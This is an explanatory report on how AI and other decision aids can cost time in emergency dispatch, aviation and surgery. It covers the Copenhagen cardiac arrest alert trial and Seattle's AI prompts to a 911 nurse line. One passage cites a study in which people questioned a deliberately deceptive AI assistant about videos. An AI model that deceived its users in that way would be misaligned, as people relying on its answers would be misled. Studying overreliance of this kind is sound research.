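# When AI assistance slows time-critical human work more than it helps

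## How a decision aid can cost time

A decision aid is software that warns, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the decision. Some aids apply a fixed rule, such as an alarm that sounds when an aircraft descends below a set altitude. Others use machine learning to estimate a probability, and the newest use language models to write advice. Emergency dispatchers, hospital clinicians, air traffic controllers and traders all work with such software, and much of it is meant to help them act sooner. It can also delay them, because they have to wait for its output, read it, judge whether it is right and, quite often, dismiss it. The net delay from an aid is the time it adds to the work minus the time it saves, so it is negative when the aid saves time overall.

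### The clock on one call

When a person's heart stops, early chest compressions from a bystander can make the largest difference to survival, but the bystander often needs a dispatcher to explain over the phone how to give them. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) timed such calls in Copenhagen, where a machine-learning model processed the conversation and updated its estimate of cardiac arrest every second. The timeline below uses their averages, which do not all cover exactly the same calls.

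| Time from start of call | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Police and medical dispatcher begin the handover |
| 15 s | Handover ends |
| 83 s | The model's alert appears on the dispatcher's screen |
| 103 s | The dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest |
| 151 s | The dispatcher starts giving instructions for resuscitation |

The critical path is the chain of steps that must finish before the urgent action can happen. Here it runs from the handover through the dispatcher's questions and recognition to the first instruction. A delay outside the path, such as in writing up the call afterwards, does not delay the compressions. The model's computing time is also outside the path, because the dispatcher keeps talking to the caller while it runs. The alert came about 20 seconds before the average time of recognition, so it could have saved roughly that much time. It could not directly shorten the 48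 seconds between recognition and the first instruction.

The Copenhagen alert was conspicuous but did not stop dispatchers from working. They could heed it and send an ambulance and a physician at once, or override it by dismissing it and carrying on. An aid like this runs while the person works and takes almost none of their time until an alert appears.

If the dispatcher had to wait for the model's output before assigning a priority to the call, the model would be an inserted step and would delay every call, including those about a broken wrist. The time a person spends waiting for an aid's output is added latency. A parallel aid can run on a slow computer without adding any, because the person keeps working while it runs.

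Added steps can be worth the time they take, and they need not involve software. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, gives the example of airline crews reading their takeoff clearance, including the runway, back to the controller. He considered this an effective check against mistakes on either side, "but not without a cost", because each readback takes up time on a shared radio frequency, and congestion there can cause misunderstandings.

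### The basic sum

Once an alert is on the screen, the person has to decide whether to believe it. The time and attention that go into checking whether an aid's output is right make up its verification burden. With that, the net time cost can be written as a sum:

Net time cost per case = (share of cases with an alert × time to read and check it) + any waiting − (share of cases in which the aid brings the right action forward × time saved)

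Two hypothetical aids each screen 1,000 cases, of which 80 are real emergencies. Each emergency that either aid detects gets help a minute sooner. One aid is a simple rule. The other is a model that detects more of the emergencies and raises fewer false alerts, but the person has to wait five seconds for it to run and then spend longer reading its output, which includes an explanation.

| | Rule | Model |
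|---|---|---|
| Emergencies found, out of 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Alerts, right or wrong | 100 | 80 |
| Time to read and check each alert | 10 s | 20 s |
| Waiting in every case | 0 s | 5 s |
| Time saved per emergency found | 60 s | 60 s |
| Net time cost per case | −1.4 s | +3.0 s |

The rule's net time cost is (0.10 × 10) + 0 − (0.04 × 60), or −1.4 seconds per case. The model's is (0.08 × 20) + 5 − (0.06 × 60), or +3.0 seconds. Over the 1,000 cases, the rule saves about 23 minutes and the model adds 50, although the model is more accurate by any ordinary measure. If the model ran in parallel, so that nobody waited for it, its net time cost would be −2.0 seconds per case and it would beat the rule. The two would be level if the wait were 0.6 seconds per case.

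The last term, time saved, is the easiest to get wrong. It is the difference between when the person acted and when they would have acted without the aid. If a correct alert arrives after a nurse has already started treatment, it adds reading time and saves no time. A fair comparison therefore measures how long a task takes a person alone and how long it takes with the aid. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) measures both times in its experiments and compares them with what people predicted, since users may misjudge how long they take with or without an aid.

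The sum also counts every second equally, so a second lost on a sprained ankle cancels a second gained on a cardiac arrest. That is plainly wrong as a measure of safety, and an evaluation has to weight seconds by the harm that delay does. The sum leaves out queues too, although when staff are busy, time spent on one case delays everyone waiting behind it.

### Why alerts for rare conditions are mostly false

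An aid's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are true. It depends on the quality of the detector and heavily on how common the condition is. If 100 of 10,000 emergency calls are cardiac arrests, a detector that catches 90% of the arrests and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 calls will raise 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. Its positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. If 1,000 of the calls were arrests, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be true.

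If 15% of alerts are correct, staff read six or seven for each arrest the detector finds. At ten seconds to read and check each alert, that is about 65 seconds of work per arrest found. An aid that brought help a minute sooner each time would still take slightly more time than it saved, though most people would gladly accept that for a cardiac arrest. The detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to 0.9% for half of its alerts to be correct at this base rate.

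The real figures are similar to the invented ones. Blomberg and colleagues counted 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, or 0.7%, among the 169,049 calls that the Copenhagen model processed. The model identified 85.0% of the arrests and correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of the other calls, but only 17.8% of its alerts were for real arrests (its positive predictive value). The rarity of arrests also lowered the dispatchers' positive predictive value, which was 55.8% even though they correctly did not suspect an arrest in 99.6% of the other calls. An earlier Copenhagen study, which ILCOR (2024), the international committee on resuscitation, includes in its evidence tables, found positive predictive values of 20.9% for the model and 33.0% for dispatchers.

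A designer can raise the positive predictive value by setting a stricter threshold, but the aid will then miss more real cases. For deadly conditions, designers have good reason to accept false alerts, so a low value is often a deliberate choice.

A false alert warns of a condition that is not present, while a nuisance alert is correct by its own rule but gives the person no useful information. Better detection removes only the false alerts. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, describe two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. When the aircraft briefly point at each other, the conflict alert goes off because their current headings would bring them together. The controller knows that both will keep turning and never meet, but has no way to tell the system. Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts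 and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route airspace needed no intervention.

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or less often to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. Each false or nuisance alert takes a few seconds to deal with and may also slow the person's response to the next true one, which reduces the time saved. Ruskin and colleagues note that the effect is a particular problem under high workload, when an operator has no time to work out how far to trust an aid and abandons it. In experiments they review, errors in one aid also reduced users' trust in other aids that were perfectly reliable.

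An aid can still be useful despite a high rate of false alerts. Early ground-proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain, gave many false alarms, and crews were often unsure what had set them off. Wiener nevertheless judged the systems highly effective overall at preventing such crashes, which had been a recurring problem for airlines in the 1970s.

### Clumsy automation

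The time it takes to read an alert, treated so far as fixed, in practice varies with how busy the person is. Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for aids that handle this badly. He spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who were flying the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated aircraft. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports that the pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about what automation did to their workload. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives the definition of clumsy automation that later work relies on, which is technology whose benefits come when workload is low and whose burdens come when workload, tempo or stakes are high.

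A flight management computer follows a route that the pilots type in. It reduces the crew's work during cruise, but near a busy airport the controller keeps changing the instructions, and each change can require the pilots to recall the right format and press keys across several display pages. In one crew's incident report, which Wiener reprints, a controller had told them to cross a certain point at 27,000 feet. The captain and first officer disagreed about how best to program the descent, used up the time in which they should have been descending, and crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high. They had delayed the descent to work on the programming, although they could have started down without it and eventually did.

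Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots and received 135 replies. The pilots' reported problems included 54 cases in which the computer rejected an entry, often when the pilot was short of time. This happened because three slightly different versions of the software were in service and required different formats. Pilots learned to switch to simpler modes when they were busy, which they called "escaping" from the computer.

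Woods and colleagues found the pattern again in heart surgery, with a device that controlled the flow of drugs into the patient. An anaesthetist might have six running at once. The devices gave the most alarms, and were hardest to troubleshoot, as the patient came off the heart-lung machine, when the anaesthetist was busiest.

The worse the trouble in a process, the more a person has to monitor, work out and communicate to deal with it. Woods and Sarter (1998) call this the escalation principle in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. If each of those activities goes through an interface, the work of operating the interface grows too. An aid can therefore reduce the average workload and still make the worst ten minutes of a shift worse. Evaluators should look for this during surges, when demand approaches or exceeds what the staff can handle, and measure the tail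 delay, meaning the delay in the slowest cases (the slowest 5%, for example).

### How far the older evidence reaches

Much of the field evidence concerns older alerting software, with fixed thresholds, menus and alarm tones. It applies to newer AI only where the mechanism is the same. A doctor who has to click away a pop-up loses the same seconds whether a rule or a neural network triggered it, and with any type of detector, false alarms can outnumber true ones when the condition is rare. However, the 737 pilots' trouble with entry formats is weak evidence about a system that accepts ordinary speech.

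Newer systems' output may well take longer to check. People can take in a conflict alert at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph of advice and weigh its reasons. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that AI produces an analysis in moments but establishing that it is reliable remains slow, even when it turns out to be sound, though the paper is about scientific research, where people have far more time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts with an AI assistant took longer per task with every form of help tested, and much longer when the assistant showed its evidence. Distrust can also slow people down. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people who questioned a deceptive assistant about short videos were 1.5% slower than people who had only the video, possibly because some of them suspected the answers and checked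 them. With long videos, people who used the deceptive assistant were still 24.1% faster.

People in urgent work can also skip the check. Studies reviewed in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, found that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and evaluate the suggestion better when they have enough time afterwards. A dispatcher who accepts every recommendation without checking it has a verification burden of zero, so the sum above makes the aid look excellent even though the dispatcher will not catch a wrong recommendation.

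## The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts

Blomberg and colleagues showed Copenhagen's dispatchers a model's cardiac arrest alerts on some calls and hid them on others. The dispatchers did not accept every alert, and they recognised cardiac arrests no sooner when they could see the alerts, even though the same model had already outperformed dispatchers on recorded calls.

### The recordings from 2014

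In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The Danish company Corti, whose software Seattle's 911 centre has also used, built the model. It transcribes the call and estimates from the text whether the patient's heart has stopped. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. It detected 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed 10 that they recognised. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

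On the calls where both recognised the arrest, the model was faster by 26 seconds on average. This is more than the ten-second gap between the medians because the model was far ahead on some of the slow calls. Dispatchers took more than about 97 seconds in their slowest quarter of calls, while the model took more than about 70 seconds in its slowest quarter. An alert could help most on the slow calls.

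The model detected 85.0% of arrests on live calls, even though it no longer had the whole conversation available, as it did when it judged the recordings. Its lead over dispatchers is harder to establish. Blomberg and colleagues counted an arrest as recognised when the dispatcher or caller said something that showed it, such as mentioning a cardiac arrest or the need for chest compressions. A dispatcher who suspected an arrest at 40 seconds, asked one more question and spoke up at 54 therefore has a recorded time of 54 seconds. Some of the model's apparent lead may be time in which the dispatcher already suspected an arrest.

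### Shown and hidden alerts

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019 and used the same model without retraining it. Whenever the model suspected an arrest on an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. When the alert was hidden, the software only recorded the time. This is a good design for measuring time because each hidden alert marks when a warning could have appeared on a call handled without one.

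The dispatchers had some preparation. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021), written with two of the trial's investigators, describes hour-long sessions at four staff meetings and a pilot month in which dispatchers saw every alert. Dispatchers also helped design the alert. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter et al., 2022) reports that, under the protocol, dispatchers were to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing when an alert appeared. Verification was thus part of the procedure and accounted for at least some of the time between an alert and a decision.

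Copenhagen received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only three-quarters of them because its servers were too small for the load. The outages didn't delay dispatchers, who worked as they had before, because the model ran in parallel. But it couldn't flag arrests on the calls it didn't process. If arrests were as common on those calls, as Blomberg and colleagues report, the installed system would have flagged about 63% of all arrests, fewer than the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised.

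The model raised 5,847 alerts, and 5,242 of those calls entered the randomisation. After exclusions, 654 confirmed arrests remained for analysis.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to the model's alert | 83 s | 80 s |
| Mean time to the dispatcher's recognition | 103 s | 102 s |
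| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to those instructions | 151 s | 149 s |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant (P = .15 for the recognition rate and .90 for the time to recognition). The times are longer than in the 2014 study partly because they are means, which a few very slow calls raise, and partly because they also include the handover from the police.

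In a later analysis, Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had immediately followed every alert in the first group, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed, and recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner. The 20 seconds is an upper limit because the calculation allows no time to read the alert or ask the two questions.

The null result is also less precise than it looks. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 14 seconds faster with alerts to 17 seconds slower. Dispatchers very probably did not gain the full 20 seconds, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of five or ten seconds. For the recognition rate, the interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 better. Blomberg and colleagues had based the trial's size on a 10-point difference, the gap they had seen between the model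 and dispatchers on recordings. An improvement that large turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests.

That rate was probably so high because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and an arrest clear enough for the model to detect is often clear to a nurse too. Some of the hardest calls were left out because the model did not flag them. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the arrests the model missed, the caller described some other condition in 31%, described normal breathing in 28%, and had trouble with the language in 23%.

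### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Distrust is an obvious possible explanation, since fewer than one alert in five was right. The software also gave no reasons or confidence level, and Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers therefore could not easily judge whether an alert was appropriate and fell back on their own judgment. The timing is consistent with this. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one they could not, so seeing the alert seems to have sped up recognition by two seconds at most.

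However, the trial would have produced the same numbers if dispatchers had taken every alert seriously and learned nothing new from it. This is quite plausible given how the model works. Its designers had made it ignore background noise, because passing buses and scraping chairs resembled the gasping of a dying patient and set off false alerts. It therefore depends on the words that the dispatcher and caller exchange. If the caller says that the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, the alert goes off, but the dispatcher has just heard both answers. The protocol's instruction to ask about consciousness and breathing probably repeated questions that dispatchers had already asked or were about to ask.

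The call recordings could help distinguish these explanations. If dispatchers believed the alerts, they should have asked about breathing sooner after a visible alert than after a hidden one, whereas distrust should have left the order and timing of their questions unchanged. Blomberg and colleagues stored the time of each alert, heeded or not, but did not report how many true alerts dispatchers heeded.

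Late alerts can explain only part of the result, because the average alert came before the average recognition. But the times varied widely, with standard deviations of well over a minute, and on the 2014 recordings a minority of calls accounted for much of the model's average lead. If the trial's calls were similar, many alerts appeared when the dispatcher was seconds from recognising the arrest or had already done so. Those alerts could save little time, and the follow-up questions could use up whatever they saved.

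Zicari and colleagues raise alert fatigue as a risk, but dispatchers probably saw too few alerts for the volume to tire them. They put the number of dispatchers at about 65, so the 2,581 alerts displayed come to about 40 per dispatcher over 16 months, or one every 12 days. Perhaps seven of those 40 were for real arrests. A dispatcher could still learn from 40 alerts that most are wrong, which is a reason to distrust them.

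Another possibility is that dispatchers learned from the alerts to recognise cardiac arrests better themselves. The same dispatchers took calls with visible and hidden alerts, so this learning would have helped in both groups and shrunk the difference between them. Blomberg and colleagues mention this as a limitation. On the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model detected, or 85%, compared with 90.5% in the trial's hidden-alert group. The rise is consistent with learning, but five years of other changes at the centre, or the trial's different exclusions, could equally have produced it.

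### The false alerts

Blomberg and colleagues removed calls with false alerts from the analysis after randomisation. This makes sense for the main question, since those calls had no arrest to recognise, but much less sense for measuring time. There were 4,283 false alerts, and dispatchers saw 2,122 of them. On each of those calls, they may have had to notice the alert, repeat two questions and decide to carry on while a caller with some other emergency waited. Because these calls were excluded, the trial could detect a benefit on calls with an arrest but not any such delay on the others.

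Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed every false alert in both groups, they would have upgraded the response on 1,519 calls, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The other two-thirds of the false alerts would not have changed the response, because those patients received the full response anyway. This suggests that many of the false alerts were for seriously ill people and that some of the repeated questions may have been useful. The estimate does not include the time dispatchers spent on those questions.

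Because the trial was randomised, comparing the lengths of the 2,122 calls with a visible false alert and the 2,161 with a hidden one would show how much time false alerts added. That comparison may still be possible, because Zicari and colleagues checked the trial's results against an anonymised dataset that they describe as including call lengths and whether each suspected arrest was real. Among confirmed arrests, calls with a visible alert were about 16 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published counts are enough to calculate how much time a false alert could take before it cancelled the gain from the true ones, but not how much time it actually took.

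### What twenty seconds are worth

The usual figure, given by Zicari and colleagues, is that survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. They add that almost nobody survives after 15 minutes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*, from the Australian state health agency Safer Care Victoria, applies the same 10% to the odds of survival, which is a different quantity. The figure also can't mean that a patient loses a tenth of their remaining chance each minute, since that would leave a fifth of the original chance after 15 minutes.

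One of the original studies is more exact. Larsen and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, fitted a line to the records of 1,667 patients in King County, Washington. All were in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can sometimes correct. Counting the minutes from collapse, they found:

Survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to resuscitation − 1.1 × minutes to the first shock − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

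A patient who receives none of these treatments loses 5.5 percentage points of survival chance a minute, the sum of the three coefficients. Starting chest compressions 20 seconds sooner adds about 0.8 points. If the ambulance and physician also arrive 20 seconds sooner, the total gain is about 1.8 points. Only about a fifth of the patients in the Copenhagen trial had a heart rhythm that a shock could treat, including 62 in the group with visible alerts. According to this line, getting all three treatments to those 62 people 20 seconds sooner would have saved roughly one more of them. Faster treatment may help other patients too, but the line does not apply to them.

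An effect this small is hard to detect. Zicari and colleagues report that the investigators did not study survival because doing so would have required several centres or about eight years.

Missing an arrest is much worse than recognising it 20 seconds late. Safer Care Victoria's *Saving CARDIAC ARREST patient lives with artificial intelligence* (2020) puts survival below 1% when the call-taker does not identify the arrest and no bystander attempts resuscitation. Across both groups of the trial, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the model had flagged. An alert that got dispatchers to reconsider those calls could be worth having even if it saved no time on other calls.

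### Later trials

Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. The model is now old, transcribed only Danish, and sometimes failed on calls in other languages, so its error rates are a poor guide to what current speech models could do. The evidence on how dispatchers respond is harder to replace. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 for ways to improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest and found 62 studies, of which only the Copenhagen trial was randomised. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

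The most likely successor was AIDE, a project in which Ambulance Victoria developed a similar model for emergency call-takers in Australia. Hospital + Healthcare's *AI to ID cardiac arrests on 000 calls* (2020) reported A$1.36 million in funding and an estimate that the software would save 185 more lives a year, which looks optimistic. According to the Heart Foundation's *Professor Karen Smith* (2022), Victoria has more than 6,500 cardiac arrests a year, and call-takers have missed over 20% of them, or about 1,300. To save 185 people from that group alone, the model would have to detect every missed arrest and one in seven of those patients would have to survive, but survival across all such arrests is generally below 10%. The rest of the 185 would have to come from faster help for patients whose arrests call-takers already recognise.

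In August 2021 Safer Care Victoria reported that, in early results, the model made quick identification more likely, and it expected final outcomes by March 2022. In April 2022 the Heart Foundation said a randomised trial of AIDE was still to be done. Safer Care Victoria now lists the project as completed but gives no final outcomes, and no trial results appear to have followed.

Most of the other evidence comes from recorded calls. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish model that recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers, although by the end of the calls both had recognised about the same number. These results are promising in much the same way as those from the Copenhagen recordings in 2019, but they don't show how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

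Training has produced larger improvements than the alerts did. In a Danish study that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues include, recognition rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers learned to apply their existing question protocol strictly on every call. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a programme of teaching, simulation and feedback that raised recognition from 89% to 95% and cut the share of late recognitions from 21% to 6%. Both were before-and-after comparisons without randomisation, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a centre with a limited budget would have reason to try training first.

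Newer research aims to improve what happens after an arrest has been recognised. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 arrests but gave instructions on only 206 calls. *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in July 2026, is the primary paper on ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches a bystander through resuscitation. The researchers first tested general-purpose AI models, which did well on the basic steps but missed important elements of high-quality resuscitation, according to the Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*. ChatCPR scored 100% on checklists drawn from the guidelines and significantly outperformed the 911 dispatchers in recordings of real calls, according to UC San Diego's *AI powered CPR coach outperforms 911 dispatchers in guiding bystander resuscitation*.

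A checklist score measures whether the instructions are complete but not how soon the first compression happens. Complete instructions can take longer to give, and a frightened caller may interrupt, misunderstand or put the phone down. A comparison with recordings of past calls cannot show how callers would respond to the agent.

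## AI prompts in Seattle's 911 centre

Since December 2023, Corti's AI has processed every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department and shown the dispatcher a pop-up message when it classifies a caller as suitable for a nurse line. The dispatcher can then transfer the caller to a nurse in Texas instead of sending an ambulance at once. These prompts flag calls that might be less serious than they seem, the opposite of Corti's alerts in Copenhagen. A dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may therefore leave a sick person waiting for hours, whereas following a false alert in Copenhagen meant sending help faster than necessary.

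### The prompts and the nurse line

Callers did not know about the software until Beekman (2026) reported on it in the Seattle Times article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The Fire Department had begun sharing calls with Corti in 2019 and rebuilt its call-taking process around the company's software. At first it used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. The live prompts concern only the nurse line. Dispatchers make the final decision, and the department says it does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt.

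The nurse line is older than the prompts. The Seattle Fire Department launched it in February 2022 with American Medical Response (AMR), the private company that handles most of the city's ambulance trips (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). Low-level medical calls had risen by 44% between 2017 and 2021, according to Beekman's *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*. A nurse can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, book a ride-share car or order an ambulance.

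### What the 32% measures

In a 2024 press release, Corti quoted the Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, as crediting the prompts with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurses, but the department told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was 32%. This is a before-and-after figure, so rising demand or changing habits could explain part of it. Still, it suggests that Seattle's dispatchers follow at least some of the prompts, whereas the Copenhagen alerts changed very little. A prompt to transfer a call may be easier to follow because the dispatcher no longer has to handle the call afterward.

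The rise in transfers does not show that the prompts save time. Sayre had also hoped they would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he later said this had not happened. In May 2026 the department had no measures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. It has not published how often the prompts are right or how long dispatchers spend on them.

The claims about speed are weaker still. Corti announced a "double-digit" improvement in Seattle's call processing in 2021, two years before the live prompts began. The Seattle Fire Department's *2023 annual report* describes the new AI component as a way "to route calls for service more quickly", which is an aim rather than a reported result.

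The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many ambulance trips the prompts might save. Dispatchers transferred about 7,400 calls to the nurse line in 2024, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). If the prompts raised transfers by 32% throughout that year, they account for about 1,800 of those calls. The table applies AMR's breakdown of all nurse-line calls to those 1,800.

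| What happened after the transfer | Share of all transfers, 2024 | Estimate for the extra 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance to hospital | 59% | 1,060 |
| Ride-share car to hospital | 14% | 250 |
| No hospital trip | 27% | 490 |

On these assumptions, the prompts avoided about 740 ambulance trips, or two a day, in a city where AMR makes around 50,000 responses a year. The true number is probably lower if the extra callers were borderline cases who needed an ambulance more often than most.

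Two trips a day could still matter at a busy hour. In its own evaluation of its nurse line in Clark County, Washington, AMR credited the line with saving one fire department and ambulance response a day and adding nearly three hours of ambulance availability a day at peak times, according to OPB's *How nurse navigators are helping improve emergency medical response in Southwest Washington* (2024). A Seattle dispatcher cited by Firehouse said an Uber can sometimes reach a patient sooner than an ambulance, so some diverted callers may benefit too.

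### Displaced delay

Most people whom Seattle's nurses assess still go to hospital by ambulance, so the nurse line mainly changes when their ambulance comes. Suppose a town has one ambulance and each trip takes an hour. Someone with knee pain calls at 6:00 and someone with chest pain calls at 6:10. If the crew takes the calls in order, the person with chest pain waits 50 minutes. If the dispatcher sends the first caller to a nurse, the crew can leave for the second caller at 6:10 and the first at 7:10. The total wait rises from 50 minutes to 70, but the town is almost certainly safer.

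This is ordinary triage, and software that helps dispatchers do it well is useful. But part of the delay has moved from one caller to another. If another urgent call comes in at 7:05, the person with knee pain waits until 8:10, and on a bad evening more urgent calls can extend that wait for hours. If the town records only the urgent callers' waits, its figures show the delay falling from 50 minutes to zero.

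Seattle does not know how long patients wait for ambulances that nurses order, because AMR leaves those trips out of its monthly reports to the Fire Department. There were more than 4,600 of them in 2025. AMR's ambulances were previously required to arrive within 11½ minutes for more urgent calls and an hour for less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time. The company often missed these targets after the pandemic, and the city charged it almost $1.4 million in penalties for 2021. In 2022 the city amended the contract to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from the targets.

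AMR says it no longer incurs late penalties on the trips that still count, and credits the nurse line and better recruitment. The exemption may also have helped. The 4,600 exempt trips are roughly 9% of the company's responses, and the old standard allowed 10% to be late. Under a single time limit, a company that reached 82% of all its patients on time would score 90% if it could exclude 9% of trips and all of those were late. Nobody can tell how much of AMR's improvement came from the exemption without the missing wait times for those trips.

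### The Hogan case

Beekman reconstructed one long wait from call recordings and court documents. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 at 4:18 pm on 8 April 2022 because knee pain had kept her in bed all day. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and the nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan had finished both conversations by 4:26, when she called 911 again with a question, so the extra triage step took less than eight minutes. Nearly all of the delay came afterwards, in the queue for an ambulance.

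Hogan called back four times. On one call she told the dispatcher that she had congestive heart failure, but he did not reassess her. At 2:29 am AMR left a voicemail saying an ambulance was on its way. The crew did not find her and left. By then AMR had sent ambulances to three dozen people who had called 911 after her and had not gone through the nurse line. Many of them may have been in more obvious danger.

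Six weeks later, Hogan was found dead in her apartment. The medical examiner gave probable heart disease as the cause and 9 April as the date, but records list calls from her phone on 10 April. It is therefore unclear whether the wait contributed to her death. The city and AMR denied her estate's allegations, and AMR settled the lawsuit in summer 2026.

The AI prompts played no part in Hogan's case, because they began 20 months later. The OECD's incident database entry, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, links the AI to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The entry's text is AI-generated, and if it refers to Hogan's case, the dates rule out the link. Her wait is evidence about the nurse line, and the prompts now send more people there under the same exemption.

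### Limiting the wait

Beekman's *Seattle patient's 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems* describes other cities that run nurse lines but keep control over how long patients wait for an ambulance. Vancouver, Washington, also uses AMR, but it tracks nurse-ordered ambulances and can penalise the company when they are late. In Washington, D.C., nurses send callers who need an ambulance back to the 911 centre, which dispatches it under the usual standards. Fort Worth, Texas, set up automatic upgrades after repeated calls or unexpected delays, and sometimes sent a paramedic to check on the patient. Hogan's calls would probably have triggered such an upgrade. Some experts propose a simpler minimum standard that would require the ambulance to arrive within the time the nurse recommended.

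Vancouver is the largest city in Clark County, where AMR reported the gains in ambulance availability. Those gains do not seem to depend on exempting nurse-ordered ambulances from time limits.

Seattle's council took up the matter in September 2026. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the prompts as a response to "a rapidly rising call load" (KIRO 7, *Humans must be in the loop*, 2026). He also told the council that callers on the nurse line are "now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track how long those callers wait. AMR would have to agree, because the city signed a new five-year contract in September 2025 that keeps the exemption. Tim Burgess, a former deputy mayor, has since called it a mistake to stop tracking (Beekman, *Seattle 911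 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*).

Officials also told the council that the University of Washington is evaluating the AI, but gave no details. The researchers will probably need arrival times from AMR to find out what happened to the callers whom dispatchers diverted.

An earlier warning also came to light in November. In 2019, a technology officer in the city government told the Fire Department that AI on 911 calls could be biased, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended safeguards, including a plan to tell the public, but apparently little was done about them. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and experts now want the AI suspended until the department completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). If the software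 misunderstands some accents more often, callers with those accents could get more wrong prompts and more of the displaced delay. The department has published no error rates that would show whether this happens. Suspending the AI could also harm urgent callers, who would lose any ambulance time that the prompts free up.

### Translation and non-emergency calls

Machine translation can save time more directly, because it replaces a slow step that callers have to wait through. In Presidio County, Texas, dispatchers who needed an interpreter used to phone an outside service, enter a password and explain what they wanted while the caller waited. Dispatch supervisor Monica Sanchez estimated that this took at least a minute before any interpreting began, according to StateScoop's *How AI-powered live audio translation helps one Texas 911 system respond faster*. The county now uses software from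 Carbyne that shows a live translation on the dispatcher's screen.

A minute is three times the 20 seconds at stake in Copenhagen. Sanchez said that response times had already fallen after a month, but this is a supervisor's impression rather than a measurement. She found the translations very accurate apart from some spelling. A mistranslated address could still delay help by more than the minute saved, so a fair test would measure how long dispatchers take to confirm the correct address on foreign-language calls, with and without the software.

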